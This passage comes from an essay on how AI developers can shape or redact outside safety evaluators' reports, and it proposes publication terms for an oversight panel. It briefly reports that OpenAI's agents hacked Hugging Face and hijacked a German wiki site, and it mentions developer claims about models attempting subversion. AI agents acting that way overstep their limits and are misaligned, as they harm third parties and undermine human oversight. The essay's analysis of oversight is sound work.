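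OpenAI's descriptions of the other two pilots, as Mowshowitz quotes them, deal mainly with access and aims. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful actions. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make safety improvements, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire's public reports may still be useful, but they won't be the main result of an independent inspection.

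### The terms side by side

The table lists the agreements whose publication terms the parties have described in most detail.

| Agreement | What the developer may remove | Can it stop the report? | What the evaluator tells readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of OpenAI's open-weight tests, October 2025 | Confidential information, including the content of drafts | Yes, by refusing approval | That it needed approval, and what the one material edit was |
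| OpenAI's contract excerpts, November 2025 | Confidential information, including the evaluator's results on unreleased models | Yes, by refusing written approval | The contract's terms are confidential by default |
| METR's joint report on four developers, May 2026 | Any non-public information about itself | No, but it could leave silently at an early stage | Cuts that METR considered highly relevant |
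| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Any part | Yes, by veto | That Anthropic had a veto and cut nothing |
| METR's assessment inside Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | Apparently not | Whether Anthropic made cuts, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Not under the terms Apollo has described | How cuts and refused attestations affect its conclusions |
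| Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Not under the terms Transluce has described | Whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and which access requests OpenAI declined |

The newer agreements mostly limit the developer to removing information, while the older ones let it reject a whole report. Under the 2025 contract, an evaluator can't publish at all if OpenAI doesn't respond. In the joint report, a company could keep a fact secret by not responding, but it couldn't delay the rest of the report that way.

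The grounds for removing information are still wider than the government's. Unlike the rules on classification, "any non-public information" includes no test of harm, so it covers harmless details as well as the methods that Anthropic wanted to keep from competitors. Anthropic gave a much narrower reason for its cuts in November, but the redaction right that METR described did not require such a reason.

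## Whether AI developers' review would create the same dependence

A developer that can remove text from an evaluator's report has one of the CIA's powers over its overseers. The CIA's influence also depended on who gave overseers their documents, what they risked by publishing text the agency wanted removed, and who heard their complaints. Considering all of these factors, developers probably have at least as much influence over evaluators as agencies have over their overseers, though they get more of it from controlling access than from removing text.

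### Agencies and developers compared

The classification rules limit what an agency can call secret, but a developer and an evaluator can define what counts as secret however they like in their contract. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what developers may want to keep private and why. Some of the reasons resemble an agency's reasons for protecting sources and methods. For example, a detailed description of a model's safeguards could help someone get round them.

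Other motives on the list would look bad in public. A developer may want to hide its training data to avoid copyright claims. It may also want to obscure which version of a model an evaluator tested, so that it can submit one version for testing and sell another. President Obama's order forbids officials from using secrecy to conceal violations of law, but an evaluator has similar protection against a developer only if it negotiates for it.

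Inspectors general and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board have a legal right to see records, even if agencies sometimes hand them over late. Evaluators see what the developer agrees to show them. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot at OpenAI, but "OpenAI decides whether we get it", as Transluce puts it. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. (Security clearances give the executive a similar check on committee staff.)

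Access can also be short or narrow. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI gave two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, access for six days. Critics said METR had too little time and access. In December, Apollo Research's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating Apollo's assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026). A narrow assignment can keep a finding out of a report more reliably than a redaction, because the evaluator never makes the finding.

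An official who publishes secrets without permission can go to prison, while an evaluator that published over a developer's objection would more likely be sued for breach of contract and lose its access. Stealing trade secrets can be a crime, but prosecutors would have a less obvious case against an evaluator that published a finding it had promised to withhold. A lawsuit could still ruin a small nonprofit, and evaluators have no equivalent of Senate Resolution 400 that would let them publish lawfully over an objection.

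Delay does an agency little harm, and it may do a developer even less, because developers replace their models so quickly. A developer has a reason to hurry only if it wants the report, perhaps to reassure customers when it releases a model. Few agencies are eager for their inspector general's reports.

Overseers who dispute an agency's cuts can appeal to a panel, the President or Congress. These appeals are slow and often fail, but people outside the agency hear them. Transluce's disputes with OpenAI end with the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page critical of the company, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The overlap may be smaller on the committee, and its members may well side with an evaluator, but no President, legislature or court routinely reviews their decision.

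### Why evaluators might depend on developers more

Evaluators usually need the developer's permission again for their next assessment. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details. Transluce will probably be writing its report on the current pilot while negotiating with OpenAI about the fuller one. It accepts no payment for the pilot, but it can't do the later assessment unless OpenAI grants it access.

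Overseers of intelligence agencies have the same problem in a milder form. President Ford cut off Otis Pike's committee from documents, for example, but Congress can issue subpoenas and cut an agency's budget. METR has neither power, and it has acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected some of its decisions.

A developer can also hire an evaluator's staff or buy the evaluator, whereas the CIA can't buy its inspector general. Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, had been a founding member of Apollo Research before joining the company. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's rules for the pilots include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may limit this influence.

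Evaluators also have secrets to protect. If a developer sees an evaluator's test questions, it may train its models on them, deliberately or by accident, and good results on the test will then mean less. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this is hard to prevent when the evaluator can reach a model only through systems the developer runs. Transluce's staff will work on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides.

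### Why they might depend on them less

The CIA has no competitors, but an evaluator that falls out with OpenAI can still work with Anthropic, Google or Meta. It can therefore be somewhat blunt, though it would have less freedom to break its contract, because the other developers would notice. No other developer can show it OpenAI's internal models, so the evaluator may stay in business while the public loses its only outside assessment of those models.

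Outsiders can also learn a good deal about AI models without permission, because anyone can test a released model, unlike a government surveillance programme. Models sometimes also leave evidence outside their developers' systems. According to Nolan, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site. The company had reportedly known about the hijacking for months without disclosing it.

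Evaluators can refuse a bad offer of access, or accept it and describe it publicly. Transluce wrote before its pilot began that its access was "not comparable" to that of an employee. Meinke's complaint appeared less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilots, when Apollo still had months of work to do at OpenAI. By contrast, Travis LeBlanc had to wait months to publish his criticisms of the XKEYSCORE report.

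Critical findings have also appeared, such as METR's in May on one of Anthropic's risk reports. Even a heavily redacted report can have an effect. NPR reported that METR's November study of Anthropic raised concern about AI systems building more powerful successors on their own. Some people called for new regulation in response.

Governments can also intervene. By early October, California's attorney general had issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Nolan. A company can't avoid a subpoena by withdrawing from a pilot. But these inquiries followed a public scandal, and an evaluator with an ordinary dispute over a redacted paragraph can't count on an attorney general to investigate.

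### The dismissals at OpenAI

Developers also employ the people who can tell an evaluator where to look. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's side of the investigation.

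OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the details or link the dismissals to METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

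Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the company had cited her access to an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a fuller account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They wrote that Wang had received the access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it and, when she opened a sensitive email by accident, had reported it within minutes. They wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI models can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also wrote that OpenAI was still working out its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation.

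Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have good evidence but be unable to publish it without revealing more secrets. The reason Wang says she was given also has nothing to do with METR, so the dismissals are not simply a company punishing people for helping an evaluator. The dismissals can't have influenced METR's report on the hack, which had already come out in late August.

But the case does show that a developer has considerable power over an evaluator's informants, whatever its motive. OpenAI writes the rules on how its staff handle information, decides whether they have broken them, and need not show outsiders the evidence. If the rules are unclear, an engineer who knows of a safety failure will find it safest not to tell an evaluator. The three researchers wrote that their dismissals had already made former colleagues afraid to speak.

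The law gives such an engineer little protection. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that the law protects California whistleblowers who go to the government or complain inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. Bullock, whom Nolan quotes, thought the law probably shouldn't protect the second group. That is reasonable, since any employee could otherwise hand trade secrets to any group that called itself a safety organisation, but METR was investigating at OpenAI's invitation. In government, the Inspector General Act forbids officials to punish employees for giving information to an inspector general. Officials have sometimes punished them anyway, but those employees can at least make a legal complaint.

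The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to give evaluators much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was among the four evaluators it announced in November. The evaluators' access fell well short of what Sam Altman had promised in September, but no public evidence connects this to the dismissals. The researchers had asked for clear rules on how staff could work with outside groups, and the pilots have some, such as the list of approved employees. These rules protect the people who follow them, but they also make it harder for anyone not on the list to approach an evaluator unprompted.

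### Meta's election studies

Meta's studies of the 2020 US election suggest that a developer can have significant influence over a report even without a right to cut anything from it.

In August 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, announced that it would work with academics to study the effect of its platforms on the election. Facebook (2020) promised that the researchers would write down their plans and hypotheses in advance, publish in open-access journals, and get users' explicit consent. The 17 academics took no money from Meta. They agreed at the start to publish whatever they found "without any interference from Meta", according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Meta also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to observe the project and comment publicly on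 it.

These were much better terms than most AI evaluators have had. The first papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. In some of the studies, the researchers changed what users saw in their feeds during the campaign and checked whether the users' political attitudes shifted. The feed changes did not reduce polarisation.

Wagner concluded that the studies were rigorous, transparent and trustworthy, but that the project was "not a model" for later collaborations between companies and universities. The research was independent, he wrote, "but it was independence by permission from Meta" (both quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*). He found that Meta had mostly kept its promises.

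Wagner objected that Meta could influence the research without changing the text. He thought it had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. For example, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Meta's staff expected the experiments on users' feeds to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. Wagner said one could read this as an attempt to ensure that the first headlines were about how little harm the platforms did. The order of publication can affect what readers remember, though it doesn't make any of the papers wrong.

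The academics stressed their freedom to publish, and nothing in Wagner's verdict contradicts their account. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* reported that some people involved in the project nevertheless agreed that others should not copy its model. The academics also disagreed publicly with Meta about what the results meant. Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, wrote that the results added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone caused harmful polarisation. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* called this "aggressive spin". Anyone could read the papers and compare them with Clegg's summary, so secrecy had little to do with that dispute.

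The academics also had university jobs and other subjects to study, so they could continue their careers without ever working with Meta again. If Meta could still influence their agenda, a developer presumably has at least as much influence over a nonprofit whose main work is evaluating developers' models.

### Sponsors' rights over clinical trials

For decades, drug companies have paid outside researchers to test their products, and studies of these contracts give a rough idea of what companies ask for when they control the money and data. For *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021) used Freedom of Information requests to obtain documents on 42 Danish trials with industry involvement. Ethics committees had approved the trials in late 2012 and early 2013.

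| What the trial documents allowed the sponsor to do | Trials, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Review publications in advance | 30 |
| Forbid publication for a set period | 22 |
| Delay publication | 21 |
| Make comments that the researchers had to follow | 13 |
| Stop the trial early for any reason | 23 |

The 13 sponsors whose comments were binding had something close to editorial control, which agencies never formally have. Nearly all the trials took place at several hospitals, so some of the waiting periods may have been meant only to let the combined results come out before any single hospital's. Still, explicit restrictions were far more common when a company was the main sponsor (29 of 32 trials) than when it only contributed money, staff or supplies (1 of 10).

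An older and larger sample also shows that readers rarely heard about such terms. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined 647 trial protocols from Switzerland, Germany and Canada. Of the 456 that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 gave the company the right to reject or at least review manuscripts. The wording was often too vague to separate the two rights reliably, so the study does not show how many companies had a veto. Kasenda and colleagues cite an earlier study of 88 Danish protocols, which found that sponsors could have prevented publication in half the trials.

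Kasenda and colleagues then compared the protocols with 268 published articles. Of these, 197 did not mention the agreement. In another 25, the authors implied that they had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those articles contained restrictions. METR and Apollo Research describe their terms, which is much better.

Sponsors that have a right to interfere do not necessarily use it. In the same sample, about 60% of company-sponsored trials were published in a journal, as were 60% of those that academics sponsored with some company support, even though the academics' agreements restricted them much less often. But other research has found that industry trials are less likely to be published. Publication rates also don't measure whether sponsors softened published articles.

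*Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* provides more direct evidence that people delay unwelcome results. It describes a survey of more than 2,000 academic life scientists. One in five had delayed a publication by over six months, and 28% of those, or about 6% of everyone surveyed, had done so to slow the spread of undesired results. These researchers include some who censored themselves and some whose sponsors demanded a delay.

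Most research universities in the United States and Canada have since limited how long sponsors can delay publication to remove their confidential information and prepare patent applications. The limit is usually less than six months. So companies that fund research do not always get a veto, at least over large institutions that have other sources of income. AI evaluators, however, are much smaller and have fewer alternatives.

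### What a law granting access would change

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had a legal right to the NSA's records, but it could not declassify its own report on XKEYSCORE, so it depended on the agencies to release it. The academics who worked with Meta could publish what they liked, but they needed Meta's permission to do the research because Meta gave access voluntarily. Evaluators inside AI developers usually depend on the developer for both access and permission to publish.

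A law that gave evaluators a right of access would deal mainly with the second:

| What the developer can do | Main reason it can | Would a right of access prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove sensitive evidence | Secrecy | No |
| Define all non-public information as secret | The contract | Only if the law also defined what counts as secret |
| Choose the evaluator or narrow the assignment | Voluntary access | Yes, if someone else made these choices |
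| Refuse further access after a critical report | Voluntary access | Yes |
| Veto a whole report | The contract | Only if the law also gave a right to publish |
| Discipline staff who talk to an evaluator | Employment | Only with separate protection for staff |

No law could completely remove a developer's influence over sensitive evidence, because someone who knows which details are dangerous would still have to read the report before publication, and that person would usually work for the developer.

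A right of access would have more effect on what evaluators dare to write. Transluce would not have to wonder how its January report might affect its access in the spring. Evaluators could refuse a vague redaction request without fearing that the developer would invite someone more agreeable next time. Evaluators would still have to compete for developers' approval, though, if the law required developers to admit an evaluator but let them choose which one.

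The right would also need enforcement, as Joseph Cuffari's dispute with the Department of Homeland Security shows. An evaluator would need a regulator or court that could order the developer to hand over the records quickly, before it had replaced the model.

A legal right might also make developers less helpful. They currently volunteer some information because they choose the evaluator and trust it, and a company forced to cooperate may do no more than the law demands. Alan Raul made a similar argument against moving the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board out of the White House. The argument has some merit, though developers could still offer more than the law required. A developer with something to hide is also the least likely to volunteer it, and at present it can prevent any evaluator from looking.

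## Writing publication terms for an AI oversight panel

Until a law gives evaluators a right of access, only their contract with the developer can protect their reports. A panel of outside assessors should settle its publication terms before the developer shares any secrets, because it can still refuse the job then and explain why in public. Once its members have read the files, they owe the developer confidentiality and may not be able to say publicly what a dispute over publication is about.

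Evaluators and developers have published several proposals for such terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, issued its AEF-1 standard in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. More than 100 people signed the Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September. OpenAI published its own principles four days later, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) followed on 30 September. The most detailed proposal is in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026).

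These groups overlap. Miles Brundage, an author of the paper, also signed the letter, and his co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Where the letter and the paper agree, they are good evidence of what evaluators want but weak evidence of what a developer would sign.

### Permitted grounds for a cut

The simplest option is to let the developer cut any non-public information from the panel's reports, as some of METR's agreements do. The developer can then show the panel its files without worrying about each one. But the same term lets it remove information that is only embarrassing, such as a date, as well as sensitive details such as passwords.

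The alternative is a closed list of permitted reasons for redaction. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) has such a list for the safety documents that developers must publish about themselves. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, helped write AEF-1 and has published its own version of the rules.

| Source | Permitted grounds |
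|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety |
| SecureBio, applying AEF-1 | Protected intellectual property and other confidential business information; information that could help someone cause harm |
| SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, and compliance with other laws |

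All three lists include commercial secrets, the ground a developer could most easily abuse. Nearly everything inside an AI company has some commercial value. Even a bad test result might qualify, since a rival's sales staff could use it. The word "critical" in the letter narrows this ground a little. A panel could go further and require the developer to say who could use the information and how, much as a US official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do.

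SecureBio says developers have no authority to cut results "to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". Like the ban in President Obama's order on hiding embarrassment, this rule depends on motive. A rule about effects would be easier to apply. The contract could require the developer to offer a safe substitute, such as a range instead of a number, if a cut removes the last public evidence for a finding. Anyone who has read the draft could check whether the developer has done so.

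*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposes sharing details of biological tests more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so is safe. That rule is sensible for laboratory methods, but a panel should not let it govern the whole report, because it makes no sense for a finding that a company skipped one of its own safety checks.

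SecureBio decides what is too hazardous by checking material against an existing reference set, by consulting academics, civil society and governments, or by doing both. The advantage of a reference set is that neither side can adjust it to suit a particular paragraph, because it exists before the dispute.

### Who must justify the cut

A contract can require the developer to show why a passage should be secret, as Congress required of agencies when it set up the Assassination Records Review Board. Each objection then takes work. If the panel had to show why a passage should be public, the developer could object to everything with no effort.

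A panel could borrow some wording from SB 53. Under that law, a developer that redacts one of its documents must describe the character of the redaction and the justification for it in the published version, as far as its reasons for secrecy allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. The rule covers only the developer's own documents, so a panel that wanted it to apply to its reports would have to write it into the contract.

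The five years matter because they make it possible to check the redactions later against the full text. The published justification is easier to abuse, because a company could print "trade secret" beside forty different gaps. A more useful reason would be "This paragraph gives the number of chips used for the training run, from which a competitor could estimate the size of the model." That reason often can't be published because it gives away part of the secret, so the contract should require two reasons for each cut, a full one for the panel and a short one for readers.

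This is a lot of paperwork, and developers may complain about it, but a company that asks for ten cuts will have much less of it than one that asks for a hundred.

### The deadline and what happens when it passes

In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for a "time-limited redaction process" but sets no number of days. The week's notice in METR's joint report came after the companies had cleared the facts, so a panel whose facts have not yet been cleared will need to allow more than a week.

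A deadline is worth little unless the contract also specifies what happens if the developer misses it. If the cuts then stand, the developer gains by being slow. If the panel can then publish the full text, the developer has a strong reason to answer on time, but the panel could exploit this by sending 400 pages just before a holiday. A secret published because the developer missed the deadline also can't be made secret again.

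A third option is to publish the report on the agreed date with only the disputed passages blanked out and marked as disputed. The panel restores them if it wins the dispute. The developer can then delay only those passages, and they stay unpublished if an answer comes late. Readers may still have to wait for the most important paragraph, so the dispute needs its own deadline.

OpenAI wants a different kind of delay. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles would give developers time to fix findings before publication and let them request redactions. The case for this is good when a finding would help an attacker. If a panel discovers a phrase that switches off a model's safeguards, the public gains nothing from reading it before the repair. But many findings are of no use to an attacker. If a company ignored its own safety policy,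 for example, it can't undo that with a quick repair and should not get a repair period.

A developer can also use a repair as a reason to drop a finding. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state explicit conditions and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. This is good practice because AI systems change within days. But a developer could retrain the model during the repair period and then argue that the finding had lapsed before anyone read it. The panel should keep the right to publish the finding with its original date and a note that the developer has since fixed the problem. This is also fairer to the developer, which gets public credit for the repair.

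Accuracy review can run during the same weeks, but under different rules. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without undue influence on the conclusions, so the panel should have the last word on corrections. A contract that combines accuracy and secrecy review into a single "approval" gives the developer a say over the conclusions, even if the parties didn't intend that.

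### Who decides disputes

If the developer decides disputes over cuts to the panel's report, it will rarely rule against itself. The panel knows best how each cut would affect its findings, but it has an interest in publishing a striking report and may not see why a detail is dangerous. A committee of the developer's board, as in Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, keeps confidential information inside the company but is still part of the organization being overseen.

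The remaining option is an outside arbiter. Brundage and colleagues want governments to set up a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. Its standards would need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could also keep a list of people qualified to settle redaction disputes, though Brundage and colleagues don't propose an arbiter for these. Until it exists, the panel and the developer would have to agree on an arbiter in their contract, preferably someone whose pay doesn't depend on the ruling.

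Finding that arbiter may be hard in such a small field. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that a question on AEF-1's checklist covers only staff who "simultaneously" work for the developer or its direct competitors. This misses people who left last month, finished a consulting contract or are waiting for a job offer. Bak-Coleman's example is METR's November assessment of Anthropic, where one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job but the answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". METR disclosed this itself, in material Bak-Coleman links to. The journal *PNAS* asks its authors about the previous 48 months. An arbiter should answer the same question, along with one about pending offers.

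### The redaction statement

A redaction statement can cover the whole report or each finding separately. Under AEF-1 as SecureBio applies it, the evaluator indicates whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. That is much better than saying nothing, but one sentence for a long report leaves readers unsure which conclusions to doubt. A panel could instead label each finding according to whether all, some, or none of the important evidence for it is public.

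Both sides can abuse the statement describing a gap. The developer may insist on approving it, arguing that the description reveals what was withheld. The panel may use it to insinuate, as in "We found something serious that we cannot discuss", a damaging claim that the developer can't answer without disclosing the secret. Agreeing on the labels in advance prevents most of this abuse, because the panel then needs no permission to use them and has little room to hint.

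Readers also need to know what the panel was trying to test. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* explains that a clear statement of an evaluation's purpose helps readers interpret the results. According to a summary by UK AISI, the British government's AI institute, the Canadian institute would still withhold information such as hazardous datasets and details of successful attacks on safeguards. A panel can therefore report that it tested whether a model would help make a pathogen, what kind of user the test assumed, and how often the model helped, without publishing the test questions.

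If the panel's members disagree about whether a cut matters, each should be free to say so. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ. Travis LeBlanc's dissent on XKEYSCORE suggests this right could be very valuable.

### Who receives the unredacted text

Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter want evaluators to have "prompt and unfiltered communication" with boards and other privileged oversight bodies. The difference matters if executives control what reaches the board, because a panel that can contact the directors itself does not have to rely on a manager to forward bad news.

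Directors can act quickly, but they have a duty to the company and may prefer a quiet fix. A regulator can compel a fix. Developers will object that government offices leak and may have to answer public records requests, and they may show a panel less if they know everything goes to the government. One compromise would be to send the regulator the full text only of findings labelled as having no public evidence, since outsiders can't check those at all.

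The Frontier Model Forum's brief also has a tier for information that only trusted expert networks should see. If a panel used this tier for its report, a few outside specialists could read the hidden evidence and say publicly whether it supports the finding. METR has already done something similar with the redacted parts of Anthropic's reports.

Redactions should also expire. The letter's time limit applies to the redaction process, not to the redactions themselves. A contract could require each redacted passage to be released after two years unless the developer gives a new reason to keep it secret. Some details, such as a method for making a pathogen, would stay secret permanently, but the testing schedule for a model that the company retired eighteen months ago probably wouldn't need to.

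### The right to publish unfavourable findings

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), from a survey of AI companies, lists several publication arrangements. Evaluators may publish without prior approval once the model is released, or after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted the text. The company may also publish the report itself after review, or commit in advance to reproducing an independently written report, without redactions, in the model card it issues with a new model.

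The last arrangement is attractive because the company can't back out if it dislikes the result. But a company that has promised to print everything has a strong reason to show the evaluator very little, so the arrangement suits tests of a finished model better than an inspection of internal records.

The panel needs a right to publish the conclusions of an inspection, and no ground for redaction should be able to override that right. Apollo Research's principles, under which evaluators set out to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer, make such a right easier to enforce. OpenAI has publicly listed four claims for Apollo's current pilot, which Mowshowitz quotes, including that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". Readers therefore know that Apollo is supposed to reach a conclusion on each claim, and they will notice if a conclusion is missing.

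A developer can still choose the claims. OpenAI's definition, as Constantin reports it, offers some protection because it requires each claim to state which risks and circumstances it applies to, its assumptions and its limits. If a claim covers only weekday use of one model, readers can at least see that limit. The panel should also be able to add findings on matters that nobody listed. Otherwise, the developer could avoid a subject by making no claim about it.

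None of this protects a panel from losing its access or being sued after it publishes. The letter's signatories want funding that continues after an unflattering report and protection against retaliatory lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 cannot address evaluators' need to be invited back. The parties could reduce the problem by signing for three assessments at once, so that the panel keeps the second even if its first report is harsh. But a developer would also be stuck with a careless panel for longer.

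### The right to report a withdrawal

Companies may be more willing to join if they can leave quietly, as METR allowed in its joint report. But a company that can do so after reading a draft effectively has a veto.

The panel could let a developer withdraw without publicity as long as the developer hasn't seen any findings. After that, the panel may publish the date of the withdrawal and the stage the work had reached. Developers will object, with some justice, that people will read guilt into any withdrawal, even if the engineers helping the panel were needed for an emergency. So the developer should be able to add its own explanation. The panel should also be able to withdraw and say so, for example if the promised records never arrive.

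It also helps to announce the assessment when it starts, as Transluce and Apollo Research did, because somebody will then ask why if no report appears.

### An invented example with 40 cuts

Suppose a panel sends a developer a draft with five unfavourable findings among many harmless ones. The developer requests 40 cuts. Of these, 25 protect real security details, 10 protect personal or customer data, and the other 5 each remove the only public evidence for one of the unfavourable findings. All the numbers in this example are invented, including how often people make mistakes.

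**If the developer has approval power,** all 40 cuts stand. The developer lets three of the unfavourable findings appear as bare statements and refuses to approve the other two. It exposes no security details because it knows what they are.

If the panel decides after hearing the developer, it accepts all 10 privacy cuts. It also accepts 23 of the 25 security cuts, but rejects the other two because it wrongly concludes that the details are harmless. It accepts one of the five cuts to evidence, because the passage describes a working way to bypass a safeguard, and rejects the other four.

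**An outside arbiter decides within 14 days.** The panel contests the same six cuts, and only those go to the arbiter. The arbiter spots one of the panel's two security mistakes but misses the other. Of the four cuts to evidence, the arbiter reverses three and upholds the fourth, because the removed text would show competitors how to copy a training method.

| Result | Developer approves | Panel decides | Arbiter decides |
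|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts that stand, out of 40 | 40 | 34 | 36 |
| Unfavourable findings published with evidence | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Unfavourable findings published without evidence | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Unfavourable findings not published | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Security details exposed by mistake | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Most of the cuts stand under every rule, so a developer could truthfully announce that 85% of its requests were upheld even under the toughest rule. The disagreement is about the six passages for which the rules give different results.

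Compared with developer approval, the panel's rule adds evidence to four findings and exposes two security details. The arbiter's rule adds evidence to three findings and exposes one detail. The arbiter's rule is therefore better than the panel's if exposing the extra detail would do more harm than losing the evidence for one finding. It certainly would if the detail were a flaw that lets someone steal the model, but it probably wouldn't if the detail were the location of a data centre that local news had already reported.

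The terms also need to say what happens to disputed passages if the arbiter misses the deadline. Suppose two disputes are still open after 14 days, one over a security detail that the arbiter would have protected and one over a piece of evidence that the arbiter would have released. If the disputed cuts stand, only two findings have public evidence and one security detail gets out. If the disputed text is published, three findings have public evidence but two security details get out. The safer default is to leave the passages blank temporarily and require the arbiter to finish, because the evidence can still be published later, while publishing a secret can't be undone.

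The results depend heavily on a guess that the panel misjudges two of 25 security details, or 8%. If it misjudged five, giving it the final say would expose five details for the same four findings, and a developer would be right to refuse.

### What developers could reasonably object to

**Leaks** become more likely with every extra reader, whether an arbiter, a board committee or a regulator. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. An arbiter could work the same way and read only the disputed passages, with enough surrounding text to understand them. But fewer people could then check the evidence, so one reader's mistake would be more likely to go unnoticed.

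Developers also worry about competitors, and AEF-1 could do more to reassure them. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake in them but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now working inside OpenAI. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire or learns anything from it, but OpenAI would have good reason to ask. When American heart specialists write medical guidelines, a panellist with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. An oversight panel could apply this rule to votes on cuts, though it may also need to exclude the conflicted member from the discussion if the passage is itself a trade secret.

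The hardest objection to answer is that panels will sometimes misjudge what is dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum warns that detailed documentation of safeguards could help people exploit them, and the developer's engineers usually know best which details those are. A hearing before each decision helps. It would also help to agree, before the panel sees anything, on a short list of details that it will never print: passwords, where the company stores its models, and working attacks on safeguards that the company has not yet repaired. A panel can nearly always support a finding without these. The panel in the example would not have exposed either of the misjudged details if both had been on such a list.

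The list has to stay short and specific, or the developer will use it to keep embarrassing information from being published. The contract should also cover what happens if the panel publishes a secret by mistake. The panel would tell the developer at once and take the passage down, and the developer could pause access to similar material until both sides know how the mistake happened. The developer should not be able to end the assessment over one mistake, because it would then have a reason to look for one if it disliked the rest of the report.
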